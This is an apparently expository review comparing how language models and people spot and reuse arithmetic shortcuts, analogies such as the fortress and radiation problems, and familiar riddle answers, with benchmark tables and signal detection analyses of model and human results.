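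An overall rate also hides differences between kinds of shortcut. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3-30B often rewrote 99 × 37 as (100 − 1) × 37. GPT-4o-mini computed 7,891 − 7,889 = 2 partway through solving 3,456 + 7,891 − 7,889. But a keyword search found no sign of option elimination in GPT-4o-mini's responses to the neutral prompt on items designed for that shortcut. With encouragement, GPT-4o-mini used option elimination in 60% of its responses, while Llama-3.1-8B used it in only 4%.

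At sixteen digits, the neutral rates on shortcut items were higher, at 37 to 59%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models increasingly discover shortcuts as problems get harder. The controls support this for some models but not for others. Between four and sixteen digits, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 27 to 37% on shortcut items but only from 18 to 22% on controls, and Llama-3.1-8B's rates followed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 20 to 57% on shortcut items but even more on controls, from 1 to 48%, and its d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.2. Qwen3-30B's rate rose by about 20 points on both. These two models may have estimated more because exact calculation had become too long, whether or not a shortcut was available.

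### The same gap in people

People also use shortcuts less when nobody mentions them. In *Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle*, Gaschler, Vaterrodt and colleagues (2013) gave schoolchildren and university students timed booklets of sums. In some booklets, 4 + 9 + 8 came just before 4 + 8 + 9, which has the same answer. Others had sums like 4 + 5 + 6, where adding 4 and 6 first makes ten. Matched booklets had sums of the same size without these features. Anyone using the shortcuts should finish more sums in the booklets that allowed them, so the researchers did not need to ask about strategies or classify written working.

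The results suggested that pupils used both shortcuts unasked from the third grade onwards. They did so at a substantial rate, but less often than participants in a smaller experiment with 26 children, where the researchers told them about the shortcut. If a model uses shortcuts more often when prompted, that is therefore not in itself a sign that it lacks something people have.

In *Spontaneously spotting and applying shortcuts in arithmetic*, Godau, Haider and colleagues (2014) treat unprompted use as part of expertise, since people rarely have someone to tell them which piece of knowledge applies. They also mention a separate experiment in which teaching children one shortcut made it harder for them to find another based on the same principle. Instruction can therefore increase the use of a strategy but make people less flexible, which is one reason to measure spontaneous use separately.

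### Did the shortcuts make the answers more accurate?

Encouragement made three of the five models more accurate, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from shortcuts. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the change in accuracy from the neutral to the encouraging prompt, in percentage points, first for shortcut items and then for controls.

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
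|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +1 / +1 | +8 / +7 | +15 / +18 | +12 / +9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 / +2 | +5 / 0 | +17 / +5 | +12 / +13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4 / +2 | +6 / −2 | +7 / +7 | +3 / +5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1 / −3 | −2 / −12 | 0 / −7 | 0 / −16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 / −12 | −7 / −3 | −5 / −1 | +4 / +9 |

On the project's web page, Zhuang and colleagues write that the encouraged strategies "succeed only where valid shortcuts exist". Qwen3-8B fits that description fairly well, since its accuracy hardly changed on shortcut items and fell by up to 16 points on controls. Llama-3.1-8B mostly lost accuracy on both, so the two 8B models gained little or nothing from using more shortcuts.

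GPT-4.1-mini is an exception. Averaged over the four lengths, it gained about 9 points on both shortcut items and controls. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons better when encouraged and does not apply shortcuts blindly. Yet its measured use of shortcuts on four-digit controls rose from 1% to 70%. If the judge was right about those responses, the model was applying shortcuts almost everywhere, and this somehow helped on problems designed to have none.

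Despite the equal gains, there may be a benefit specific to shortcuts on top of a general one, because GPT-4.1-mini had less room to improve on shortcut items. At eight digits, its error rate fell from 20 to 5% on those items, a cut of three quarters, and from 35 to 17% on controls, a cut of about half. The best direct evidence for a shortcut-specific benefit comes from Qwen3-30B, whose gain at eight digits was 12 points larger on shortcut items than on controls. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error if the scores vary independently, but it disappeared at sixteen digits.

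Part of the general benefit may come from controls that are easier than intended. The control 47 × 40 is simple mental arithmetic and breaks the benchmark's own rule that numbers in controls should not be multiples of ten. Another published control is 33 × 87, with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. It can be solved by elimination, because the answer must be less than 33 × 90 = 2,970 and only 2,871 is, although Zhuang and colleagues describe this as impossible. A model that estimates has a good chance of getting this control right, even though estimation here counts as over-application in the test.

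The benchmark's token limit, which favours prompts that ask for brief answers, probably contributed as well. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models with extended reasoning used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, roughly 10 to 60 times that limit.

The gains were also concentrated in a few kinds of problem. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 32%, not far above guessing, to 84% on eight-digit fraction comparisons, and by 26 points on option-elimination items. Each kind makes up an eighth of the items, so these two account for nearly 10 points of the model's 15-point gain. Both require a long calculation without the shortcut. GPT-4o-mini lost 2 points on magnitude estimation, where the numbers are already close to round ones.

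Full calculation could be more accurate than shortcuts where it was practical. On four-digit problems, GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of shortcut items correctly when the prompt forbade shortcuts and required every step, compared with 84.5% when it encouraged shortcuts. On controls, it scored 87.2% and 63.0% respectively. GPT-4.1-mini did better with encouragement on shortcut items (96% against 91%) but worse on controls (83% against 90%). At eight digits, forbidding shortcuts cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy to 60% on shortcut items and 29% on controls. Working step by step by default is therefore reasonable for short numbers, even if the usage rates make it look like a missed opportunity.

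### Can the models tell when a shortcut fits?

To test applicability judgement, Zhuang and colleagues asked the models directly whether mental arithmetic or "a clever observation" would solve a problem much faster than step-by-step calculation. The models had to answer yes or no, then explain in one sentence. They said yes to almost everything:

| Model | Yes to shortcut items | Yes to controls | Correct overall |
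|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 96% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 79% | 61% |

GPT-4o-mini got the highest score by saying yes every time, because about two thirds of the 251 items had a shortcut. The overall scores therefore don't measure how well models judge whether an item has a shortcut.

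Signal detection analysis separates a model's bias towards answering yes or no (c) from its ability to tell shortcut items from controls (d′). For GPT-4.1-mini, z(0.89) is 1.23 and z(0.84) is 0.99, so d′ is about 0.23 and c is about −1.1. The model had a strong bias towards yes and almost no ability to tell the items apart. With this many items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.2, so even that small ability could be due to chance. The d′ is 0.13 for Qwen3-30B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini answered every question the same way, but the usual correction for rates of 100% would still give it a d′ of about 0.2, only because the test has twice as many shortcut items as controls.

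GPT-4.1-mini's own solutions suggest that it can distinguish the two kinds of problem. When it solved four-digit problems under the neutral prompt, its shortcut use separated the two kinds with a d′ of 1.5. The model therefore had the information in some form, but that information hardly affected its answers to the direct question. This may be because it had to answer yes or no before writing anything else. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't reverse the question to check whether the model preferred the word "yes".

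The question is also broader than the scoring because it covers any clever observation, not just the shortcut that the control was built to block. "Yes" is therefore a good answer for 47 × 40 and arguably for 33 × 87. The models' bias is too large for a few such items to explain, but the true rate of false alarms must be somewhat lower than the rate in the table.

Recognising a strategy in a finished solution was easier. Zhuang and colleagues showed the two GPT models 80 solutions and asked whether each used a shortcut or ordinary computation. GPT-4.1-mini classified 91% of the shortcut solutions and 92% of the ordinary ones correctly, a d′ of about 2.7. GPT-4o-mini recognised 94% of the shortcuts but misclassified 42% of the ordinary solutions as shortcuts. The researchers conclude that models can identify a shortcut in a finished solution but can't reliably predict when one is appropriate.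 The two tasks differ in more than timing, though, because the prompt for finished solutions listed signs of a shortcut, such as estimation and cancellation. A finished solution may also contain words that match the list, like "approximately", which a bare problem does not.

### Writing new problems

Zhuang and colleagues also gave the models a description and an example of one kind of shortcut, and asked for a new pair of problems, one with the shortcut and one without. A program then checked each pair on six points, including whether both answers were correct and whether the shortcut worked. In 96 attempts each, Qwen3-30B produced 23 pairs that passed every check (24%), Qwen3-8B produced 19, GPT-4.1-mini 17, GPT-4o-mini 9, and Llama-3.1-8B 2 (2%).

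A pair fails if it misses any check, so modest error rates on individual checks add up. Qwen3-30B passed each of five checks (the two answers, the shortcut, the control and the match between versions) 65 to 87% of the time. If these checks were independent, it would pass all five about 21% of the time, close to its actual 24%. For every model, more than half of the pairs passed four or five of the six checks.

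Two of the checks test whether the model multiplied correctly, a different skill from designing a problem. GPT-4.1-mini proposed 1,980 × 2,050 as a problem to solve by rounding both numbers to 2,000. It then gave the estimate of 4,000,000 as the exact answer, instead of 4,059,000. The program also rejected the shortcut because this kind of problem requires rounding to a power of ten, and 2,000 isn't one. The estimate is within 1.5% of the exact answer, so the example shows a failure to follow the specification more than a misunderstanding of rounding.

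Other failures were more serious. Qwen3-8B, for example, proposed rounding 2,500 to 10,000. Depending on the model, between a third and nearly two thirds of the pairs failed the shortcut check. For most models, more pairs failed this check than any other. The models could often write problems that looked like shortcut problems but had numbers that didn't suit the shortcut.

The checking appears unreliable. The example outputs that Zhuang and colleagues published include four wrong answers marked as correct. One is in Qwen3-30B's pair, which they present as passing all six checks. The model gives 4,321 × 5,678 as 24,537,538, but the product is 24,534,638. If the program made the same mistakes throughout, the true success rates are lower than those reported. The finding that models often fail at this task would still hold, but the ranking of the models might change.

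### Training a model to prefer shortcuts

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, did not make the models use shortcuts more often without being told to. Zhuang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 competition problems with shortcut-style solutions written by GPT-5.1. They trained some versions to imitate solutions and others to assign a higher probability to the preferred solution in each pair. They then tested all the versions on 200 other problems.

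Under the neutral prompt, the original Qwen3-8B used shortcuts in 10% of its responses, and the six fine-tuned versions used them in 8.5 to 11.5%. The version trained to prefer the shortcut solution in every pair was at the top of that range and one trained with the preferences reversed was at the bottom, a difference of only six responses out of 200.

Zhuang and colleagues highlight that Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 68% under the encouraging prompt. The difference is again six problems, and it comes from the best of the six versions, so it could well be due to chance. The same version used fewer shortcuts than the original under that prompt (23.5% against 36.5%), wrote longer answers, and was 2 points less accurate under the neutral prompt.

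Llama-3.1-8B improved much more. Training it to imitate both shortcut and step-by-step solutions raised its accuracy on competition problems under the neutral prompt from 21.5 to 37.5%, while versions trained on only one style of solution reached an accuracy of 24 or 25%. Yet the model trained on both styles did not use shortcuts more often under that prompt. Its shortcut use fell slightly, from 5.5 to 4%.

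### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on reasoning models, or on any leading system of late 2026. The nearest independent test of strategy choice is in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026). It uses 1,000 purpose-built multiplications that each favour one of three methods: rounding and correcting, splitting one number into tens and units, or ordinary column multiplication. For example, 49 × 51 favours rounding and correcting because it equals 50² − 1, and 47 × 60 favours splitting. Such labels are debatable. The paper assigns 87 × 96 to column multiplication, although calculating it as 8,700 − 348 is also quick.

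The researchers measured the probability that two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, assigned to short sentences describing each method. On average, both models gave the sentences about splitting the highest probability, and rounding had no special advantage. The best-scoring method was the one the problem was built to favour in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 28.5% for the larger one, while choosing among the three at random would give 33%. This agrees with the finding that models rarely fit the strategy to the numbers without being asked. However, the researchers did not look at which method the models used, and a model may well use a method whose description it assigns a low probability.

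Balter and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the models on solutions that all used one method. The copies of the smaller model got 113 answers wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only one of its errors. For the larger model, the figures were 117 and four. Balter and colleagues infer that the models' own way of choosing among methods works better than any single method. However, a copy trained only on the general format of worked solutions also got worse almost without exception, so the artificial training text may have caused the damage.

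The same study shows why accuracy would be a poor measure of shortcut use in stronger models. It defines the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16, and two eight-digit numbers without zeros score 256. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50% accuracy at a difficulty of around 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to 100, and in a further test began to fail only at around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers. To do this, it wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models. Such a model can get most of these products right without a shortcut, so a shortcut would mainly save time. A test would therefore have to measure how much the model writes as well as whether it is right.

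Newer models change their methods without being asked when problems are hard, though not always to efficient shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, solved science and mathematics problems under a neutral prompt, looking for solutions that replaced the intended derivation with guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration. Among the strongest models of each family, the rate of such solutions rose from 2.2% on textbook problems to 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on a set of very hard questions. These figures are probably underestimates, because the automatic judges missed 39% of the cases that experts identified. The rise resembles the increase in shortcut use with longer numbers, but most of these methods would not count as number sense.

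One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows how much the classification of a shortcut depends on the test's purpose. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until six of them multiplied to the right number. Ren and colleagues count this as an invalid shortcut because the problem called for a derivation from number theory. But the match proves that the answer is right, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The model used the approximate size of the numbers to avoid most of the work, which is what Zhuang and colleagues hoped to see.

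## Does a hint get a model to reuse an earlier solution?

A model learns arithmetic shortcuts in training, so outsiders can seldom be sure what it has seen. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by including a strategy in the conversation, as the solution to one problem, and then setting a different problem that the same idea would solve. Psychologists tested people this way decades before anyone tried it on language models.

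### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle called the radiation problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. Few people think of this. In one experiment, only 4 of the 50 students who tackled the problem without preparation found the solution.

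In Experiment IV, participants first memorised three stories. In one of them, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads leading to it will explode under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The other two stories, about wine merchants and identical twins, were no help with the radiation problem, which everyone tried after a short break. Twelve people were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 people who were not told this, 3 found it.

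The two groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 statements, of which the group given the hint had recalled about 32 and the group without it about 34. The true difference may be even larger than the totals indicate, because two of the three people who succeeded without the hint gave only partial solutions and reported that they hadn't thought of using the stories.

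People who got the hint still had to pick the right story and work out how an army corresponds to a set of rays. Nearly all of them managed it, so the people who failed without the hint failed mostly because they didn't realise the stories were relevant.

The size of the gap varies between experiments. When Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories, 35 to 41% of people found the solution after reading the fortress story but before any hint, and about three quarters had found it after being told to use the story. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* reports a replication in which people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

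Unprompted reuse can also be common when the two problems are alike. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students had to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Without any hint, 81% of the 21 students proposed aiming several weak lasers at the filament from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks did not cover the radiation problem.

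A second experiment reversed the order, with a light-bulb story first and the radiation problem second, and varied the story in two ways. Some versions replaced the laser with ultrasound, which resembles X-rays less but makes no difference to the solution. Others changed the obstacle, so that no single machine was powerful enough and the glass was no longer at risk. These are the percentages of people who found the solution:

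| Story | Before a hint | By the end, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Replacing the laser with ultrasound greatly reduced unprompted reuse but made little difference once people had the hint. Changing the obstacle reduced success both before and after the hint. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the individual percentages are rough, but they fit the idea that a hint makes up for a lack of surface resemblance but can't fully make up for a story whose logic fits the new problem poorly.

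### Children who use a strategy only when told

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "production deficiency" for a similar gap in children, according to *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977). A child with this deficiency does not use a suitable memory strategy unasked, but can use it after training and then remembers more. Flavell distinguished this from a mediational deficiency, in which the child uses the strategy but does not remember more as a result.

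The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Flavell, Beach and Chinsky, who showed 60 children a row of pictures and pointed to some of them in turn. The children then wore a toy space helmet with the visor down for 15 seconds, while an experimenter who could lip-read watched for signs that they were naming the pictures to themselves. Five-year-olds almost never did this, but older children did more often.

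Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021) repeated this in 17 laboratories for *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*. Older children were again more likely to say the names, and five- and six-year-olds who said them remembered more than those who didn't. But many of the youngest children said the names at least some of the time, so the deficiency is less absolute than the original results suggested.

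The distinction between production and mediational deficiencies is useful for models too, as long as it describes only their results and not how they develop. If a prompt makes a model use a strategy and its answers improve, the pattern resembles a production deficiency. If the model uses the strategy more but its answers don't improve, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems of most lengths, the pattern resembles a mediational deficiency.

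Brown and DeLoache also criticise the standard experiment for dividing children into those who use the strategy and those who don't, because this doesn't show what the second group does instead. Model tests that check for only one intended strategy have the same weakness.

### The fortress story and GPT-3

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the radiation problem to text-davinci-003, a long-superseded version of GPT-3. With no story in the prompt, the model proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When the fortress story came first, it proposed aiming several weak rays from different directions. When the prompt also included the two irrelevant stories, it went back to the injection. When told to consider the earlier stories, it identified the fortress story as the most relevant and gave the intended solution.

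This closely matches the human pattern, but Webb and colleagues present it as a preliminary, qualitative test and don't count successes over many problems. The radiation problem may also have been in the model's training data, since psychologists have discussed it for decades. If so, that exposure wasn't enough for the model to produce the usual solution when the problem appeared alone.

The students had to retrieve the fortress story from memory, but the model still had the full text in its prompt. Its failure without a hint therefore can't be due to forgetting.

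A hint also doesn't help if the model can't turn the earlier solution into a workable plan. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a task in which children heard a story about a genie who moved jewels between two bottles, then had to move gumballs between two bowls with household objects. GPT-3 correctly matched the parts of the story to the parts of the task when asked, but its plans for moving the gumballs mostly made no mechanical sense.

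### Two stories and two business problems

In most of these experiments, only one story was relevant, so anyone who followed the hint had a good chance of success. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) used two stories and two problems. Each story fitted only one of the problems, so the test also required choosing the right story.

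The first story describes the radiation treatment and its solution. It fits a problem about a factory that needs a steady flow of supplies, although neither road nor rail can carry them all. The intended solution is to split the supplies into parts that converge on the factory. In the second story, shipwrecked sailors believed that dolphins pushed people towards land, because only people who reached land could report what had happened. The dolphins actually pushed people in every direction. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. The story fits a personnel problem in which a voluntary training course appeared to raise productivity by 23%, but productivity fell by 8% when the company made the course compulsory. The first figure covered only employees who had chosen to finish the course.

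The researchers tested 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4, as it was in September 2024. Each participant read, summarised and rated both stories, then worked on one problem. The hint was a sentence beginning "You can use one of the stories", and it did not say which one. The researchers judged whether each answer followed the intended idea, and separately recorded which stories the participant claimed to have used. These are the results:

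| | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint | People, no hint | People, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the factory problem | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 48 | 4 of 46 |
| Solved the personnel problem | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 59 | 17 of 46 |
| Claimed the radiation story where it fitted | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 48 | 12 of 46 |
| Claimed the radiation story where it did not fit | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 4 of 59 | 6 of 46 |
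| Claimed the dolphin story where it fitted | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 59 | 18 of 46 |
| Claimed the dolphin story where it did not fit | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 46 |

Without a hint, GPT-4 never claimed to have used either story. With a hint, it claimed to have used the story that fit in all 30 runs, but in 29 of them it also claimed to have used the story that didn't fit.

People were more cautious than GPT-4. With a hint, they claimed the fitting story in 30 of 92 cases and the other story in 12 of 92. About 71% of their claims were right, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. Puranam and colleagues conclude that people are precise but miss many analogies, while GPT-4 finds them all but adds many false ones. This somewhat overstates people's precision. Puranam and colleagues call people's claims about the radiation story without a hint perfectly precise, but only 3 of those 7 claims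 were right by the paper's own counts.

The hint also made people less cautious without making them noticeably more selective. Across both stories, their correct claims rose from 15 to 33% of cases and their false claims from 4 to 13%. Sensitivity (d′) went from about 0.74 to 0.67, while bias (c) fell from about 1.4 to 0.8. GPT-4 changed in the same direction but went almost from one extreme to the other, so its d′ would be unreliable.

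### Claiming a story and using it

GPT-4's claims are a poor guide to how it solved the problems. On the personnel problem, it gave the intended explanation in 14 of 15 runs without a hint, yet it never said that the dolphin story had helped. Puranam and colleagues count these 14 answers as uses of an analogy when they discuss problem solving, but describe the same runs as showing no analogical reasoning when they discuss GPT-4's claims.

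At least two explanations fit the results. GPT-4 may have used the dolphin story without mentioning it. Or it may not have needed the story, because survivorship bias is a standard topic in statistics and management, and a pilot scheme that participants can leave is a typical example. The design didn't include runs without either story, which would have helped to decide between these explanations, as Gick and Holyoak's unprepared students did for the radiation problem. If GPT-4 solved the personnel problem just as often in those runs, its success with the dolphin story would not be evidence of reuse.

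The factory problem gives better evidence. GPT-4 followed the intended idea in 1 of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one, so the hint changed the solution as well as what the model said about it. This is the pattern of a production deficiency. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison in which the prompt only asked GPT-4 to try again, because Puranam and colleagues describe giving the hint after a first attempt, so the model would also have had another chance to improve its answer. However, their counts for people add up to 199 only if each person appears under one condition, so it's not entirely clear how the attempts were divided.

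People also sometimes said they had used an earlier story when they hadn't found the solution. With a hint, 12 people said they had used the radiation story on the factory problem, but only 4 people solved it, so at least 8 of the 12 did not reach the intended solution. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, three people without a hint said they had used the fortress story, and only one of them found the solution. People who say they used a story may have sensed only a vague resemblance, or may be adding an explanation afterwards.

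A stricter test would check the solution for traces of the story. For example, the radiation story could have three beams in half of the runs and five in the other half. If the number of supply routes in the answers changed with the number of beams, the model must have used the story, whatever its output said about using it.

### Was the hint an order?

Puranam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 showed a demand effect, meaning that it gave the response the researchers appeared to want. A person can read "You can use one of the stories" as advice and ignore it, but a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as a request to mention the stories. If so, the false claims show how GPT-4 responds to a suggestion but reveal little about whether it can tell a good analogy from a bad one.

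The hint mentioned one story, but GPT-4 nearly always used two. The original instructions may have encouraged this by asking for as many solutions as possible, because a model that lists ideas can attach one story to each. In one answer to the factory problem, GPT-4 drew on the dolphins to suggest moving goods with underwater drones. In another, it proposed distribution centres outside the city and cited the sailors' survival as inspiration. An extra idea does no harm in a brainstorming list, and GPT-4 still solved all 30 problems after the hint. Over-applying arithmetic shortcuts is more harmful, because a bad estimate can replace the correct answer.

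Puranam and colleagues also found that most of GPT-4's false claims came from surface features, such as the sea that the dolphins and the coastal factory have in common. People more often transferred an idea whose logic didn't fit the problem. For example, one person compared the compulsory course to a strong beam that cures the tumour but damages the surrounding tissue. But another person also relied on a surface feature, taking inspiration for the factory's transport from "animals in the sea".

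Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 could pick the better analogy when it had to choose. Webb and colleagues gave models a story and two possible matches, only one of which had the same pattern of causes and effects. In an initial test, GPT-4 chose the right match almost every time when the stories involved similar characters and objects, and did better than GPT-3 when they did not. The business experiment used different stories and probably a different version of GPT-4, so the two results don't conflict directly. But Webb's result makes it risky to infer from the 29 false claims that the model couldn't recognise a poor match.

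Several changes to the prompt could separate obedience from poor judgement. The prompt could say that the stories may be irrelevant, or require the model to choose one story or neither before solving the problem. Some runs could use two stories that don't fit the problem. If the model still chose one after being told that "neither" was an acceptable answer, that would show a weakness in judging whether a story applies.

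### How far the numbers go

Fifteen runs per condition are enough to establish the largest differences, such as the change from 1 success to 15, which is far too large to be due to chance. A model that solved the factory problem 80% of the time would succeed in all 15 runs only about 4% of the time, so GPT-4's true success rate with this hint was probably higher than 80%.

It is much less certain whether the result applies to other problems. Puranam and colleagues considered 15 runs sufficient because GPT-4's answers varied little. That is reasonable for describing how one model responds to one prompt, but 15 nearly identical answers to the factory problem provide little more information than one answer does about how GPT-4 handles analogies in general. The 60 runs all came from the same model, unlike the answers from 199 different students. Both groups faced only two stories and two problems.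 Without a hint, GPT-4 solved nearly all the personnel problems and almost none of the factory ones, so an average over the two would hide that it needed the hint for only one of them.

A larger experiment would therefore need more problems before more runs, and it would also need newer models. GPT-4 is well behind the leading systems of late 2026, which were not tested and can compare the stories at length before replying. That could help them identify a useful story without a hint and reject an irrelevant one, but they might still treat a hint as an instruction.

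### Is it a fair test of machines?

The human results complicate any argument that a model lacks intelligence because it needs a hint. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) replies to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who contrast real intelligence, which solves many problems by analogy from a few ideas, with a large collection of specialised abilities. Kilov cites the fortress experiment to argue that this standard would exclude most human thinking. People seldom see such analogies unaided, and Kilov argues that they usually solve new problems by accumulating knowledge about each subject. In another experiment Kilov describes, only 50 to 68% of students transferred a mathematical procedure to a new problem, even after being told exactly which numbers corresponded.

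Results on the factory problem support this argument. Without a hint, GPT-4 solved it in 7% of runs and students solved it in 6% of cases, so failing to reuse the radiation story unprompted doesn't distinguish this model from these students.

At least under this hint, GPT-4 over-applied analogies more than people did. It claimed the wrong story in 29 of 30 runs, and people did so in 12 of 92 cases. Someone who accepts Kilov's point about spontaneous reuse can still hold that people are better at recognising when an analogy doesn't apply. Because of this difference, Puranam and colleagues recommend that models suggest analogies and people check them. Their experiment didn't test this arrangement, since no one checked GPT-4's suggestions. People who had the hint claimed the fitting story only a third of the time, so they might also reject good suggestions.

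People also over-apply familiar solutions in other settings. When Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Of those 24, 10 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading them out doesn't work because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. Some of the students may have known this, since the instructions asked for every idea, even ones they later rejected.

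Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from reusing an earlier solution. Kilov describes experiments in which chess experts used the same pattern to solve four puzzles, then used it again on a fifth and missed a better solution that less experienced players found. Their recent success was enough to make them repeat the pattern without a hint, whereas GPT-4 claimed the wrong story only after a hint.

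## When does familiar wording set off a memorised answer?

GPT-4 needed a hint before it used the radiation story. In other cases, a model uses a strategy without being asked, because the problem looks familiar.

People similarly reuse a practised method when a quicker one is available. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution was to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the last one twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100). After five problems of this kind, people got jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The practised method works here (39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18), but adding 15 and 3 is quicker. Most people who had practised used the long method, while almost everyone who had not found the short one.

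Luchins also included a problem that the practised method could not solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the method gives 42, but 28 − 3 = 25. When 98 schoolchildren worked under time pressure, only three solved it. On the problems with two solutions, more than half of the practised group switched to the simplest method after hearing the warning "Don't be blind". Psychologists call sticking with a practised method in this way the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental attitude.

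A language model's training text serves as its practice problems. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for a similar effect in two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Worked examples made the models more accurate but did not change how many steps they took. The paper treats the extra steps on simpler problems as a sign of a mental set, because people can solve those problems in one step. But the models may have needed the extra steps to get the answer right. Altered riddles are a clearer test because the familiar answer is wrong, not just inefficient.

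### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models both versions of their 30 riddles, ten times each. The altered riddles include the one about the cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday, "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" (the original answer was a piano), and a question about someone who has 10 peaches, loses 3 and has 7 left. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, without mentioning tricks. A hundred adults also answered six items each.

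The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how many of the 30 original riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Originals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
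| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had invented a trick in 90.8% of cases. People tended to make the opposite mistake on real riddles, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their errors.

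The models gave fewer inventive answers to altered riddles than to real ones, but still too many. They answered inventively on 82.7% of real riddles and 49.7% of altered ones, compared with 63.3% and 11.6% for people. If an inventive answer to a real riddle counts as a hit and one to an altered riddle as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.95 for the models together and 1.5 for people, and the bias, c, is about −0.5 for the models and 0.4 for people. So the models were more inclined to give inventive answers, and also worse at distinguishing real riddles from altered ones. These figures are rough, because a few of the real riddles have literal answers.

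The memory check links the errors to recall. Fascendini and colleagues scored how closely each completion matched the real riddle and compared that score with the model's answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of answering the real riddle correctly by 1.43, but multiplied the odds for the altered version by 0.76. If a model would otherwise get an altered riddle right half the time, its chance of doing so would fall to about 43%. General ability can't easily explain this, since it should help on both versions.

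A model can remember a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of the original riddles, but Gemini answered 86% of the altered ones correctly and Claude only 35%. Gemini also scored higher than people on both kinds of riddle. Fascendini and colleagues do not explain why Gemini did better. They report that no model used extended reasoning, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on default settings, so a model that reasons by default might have done so without showing it.

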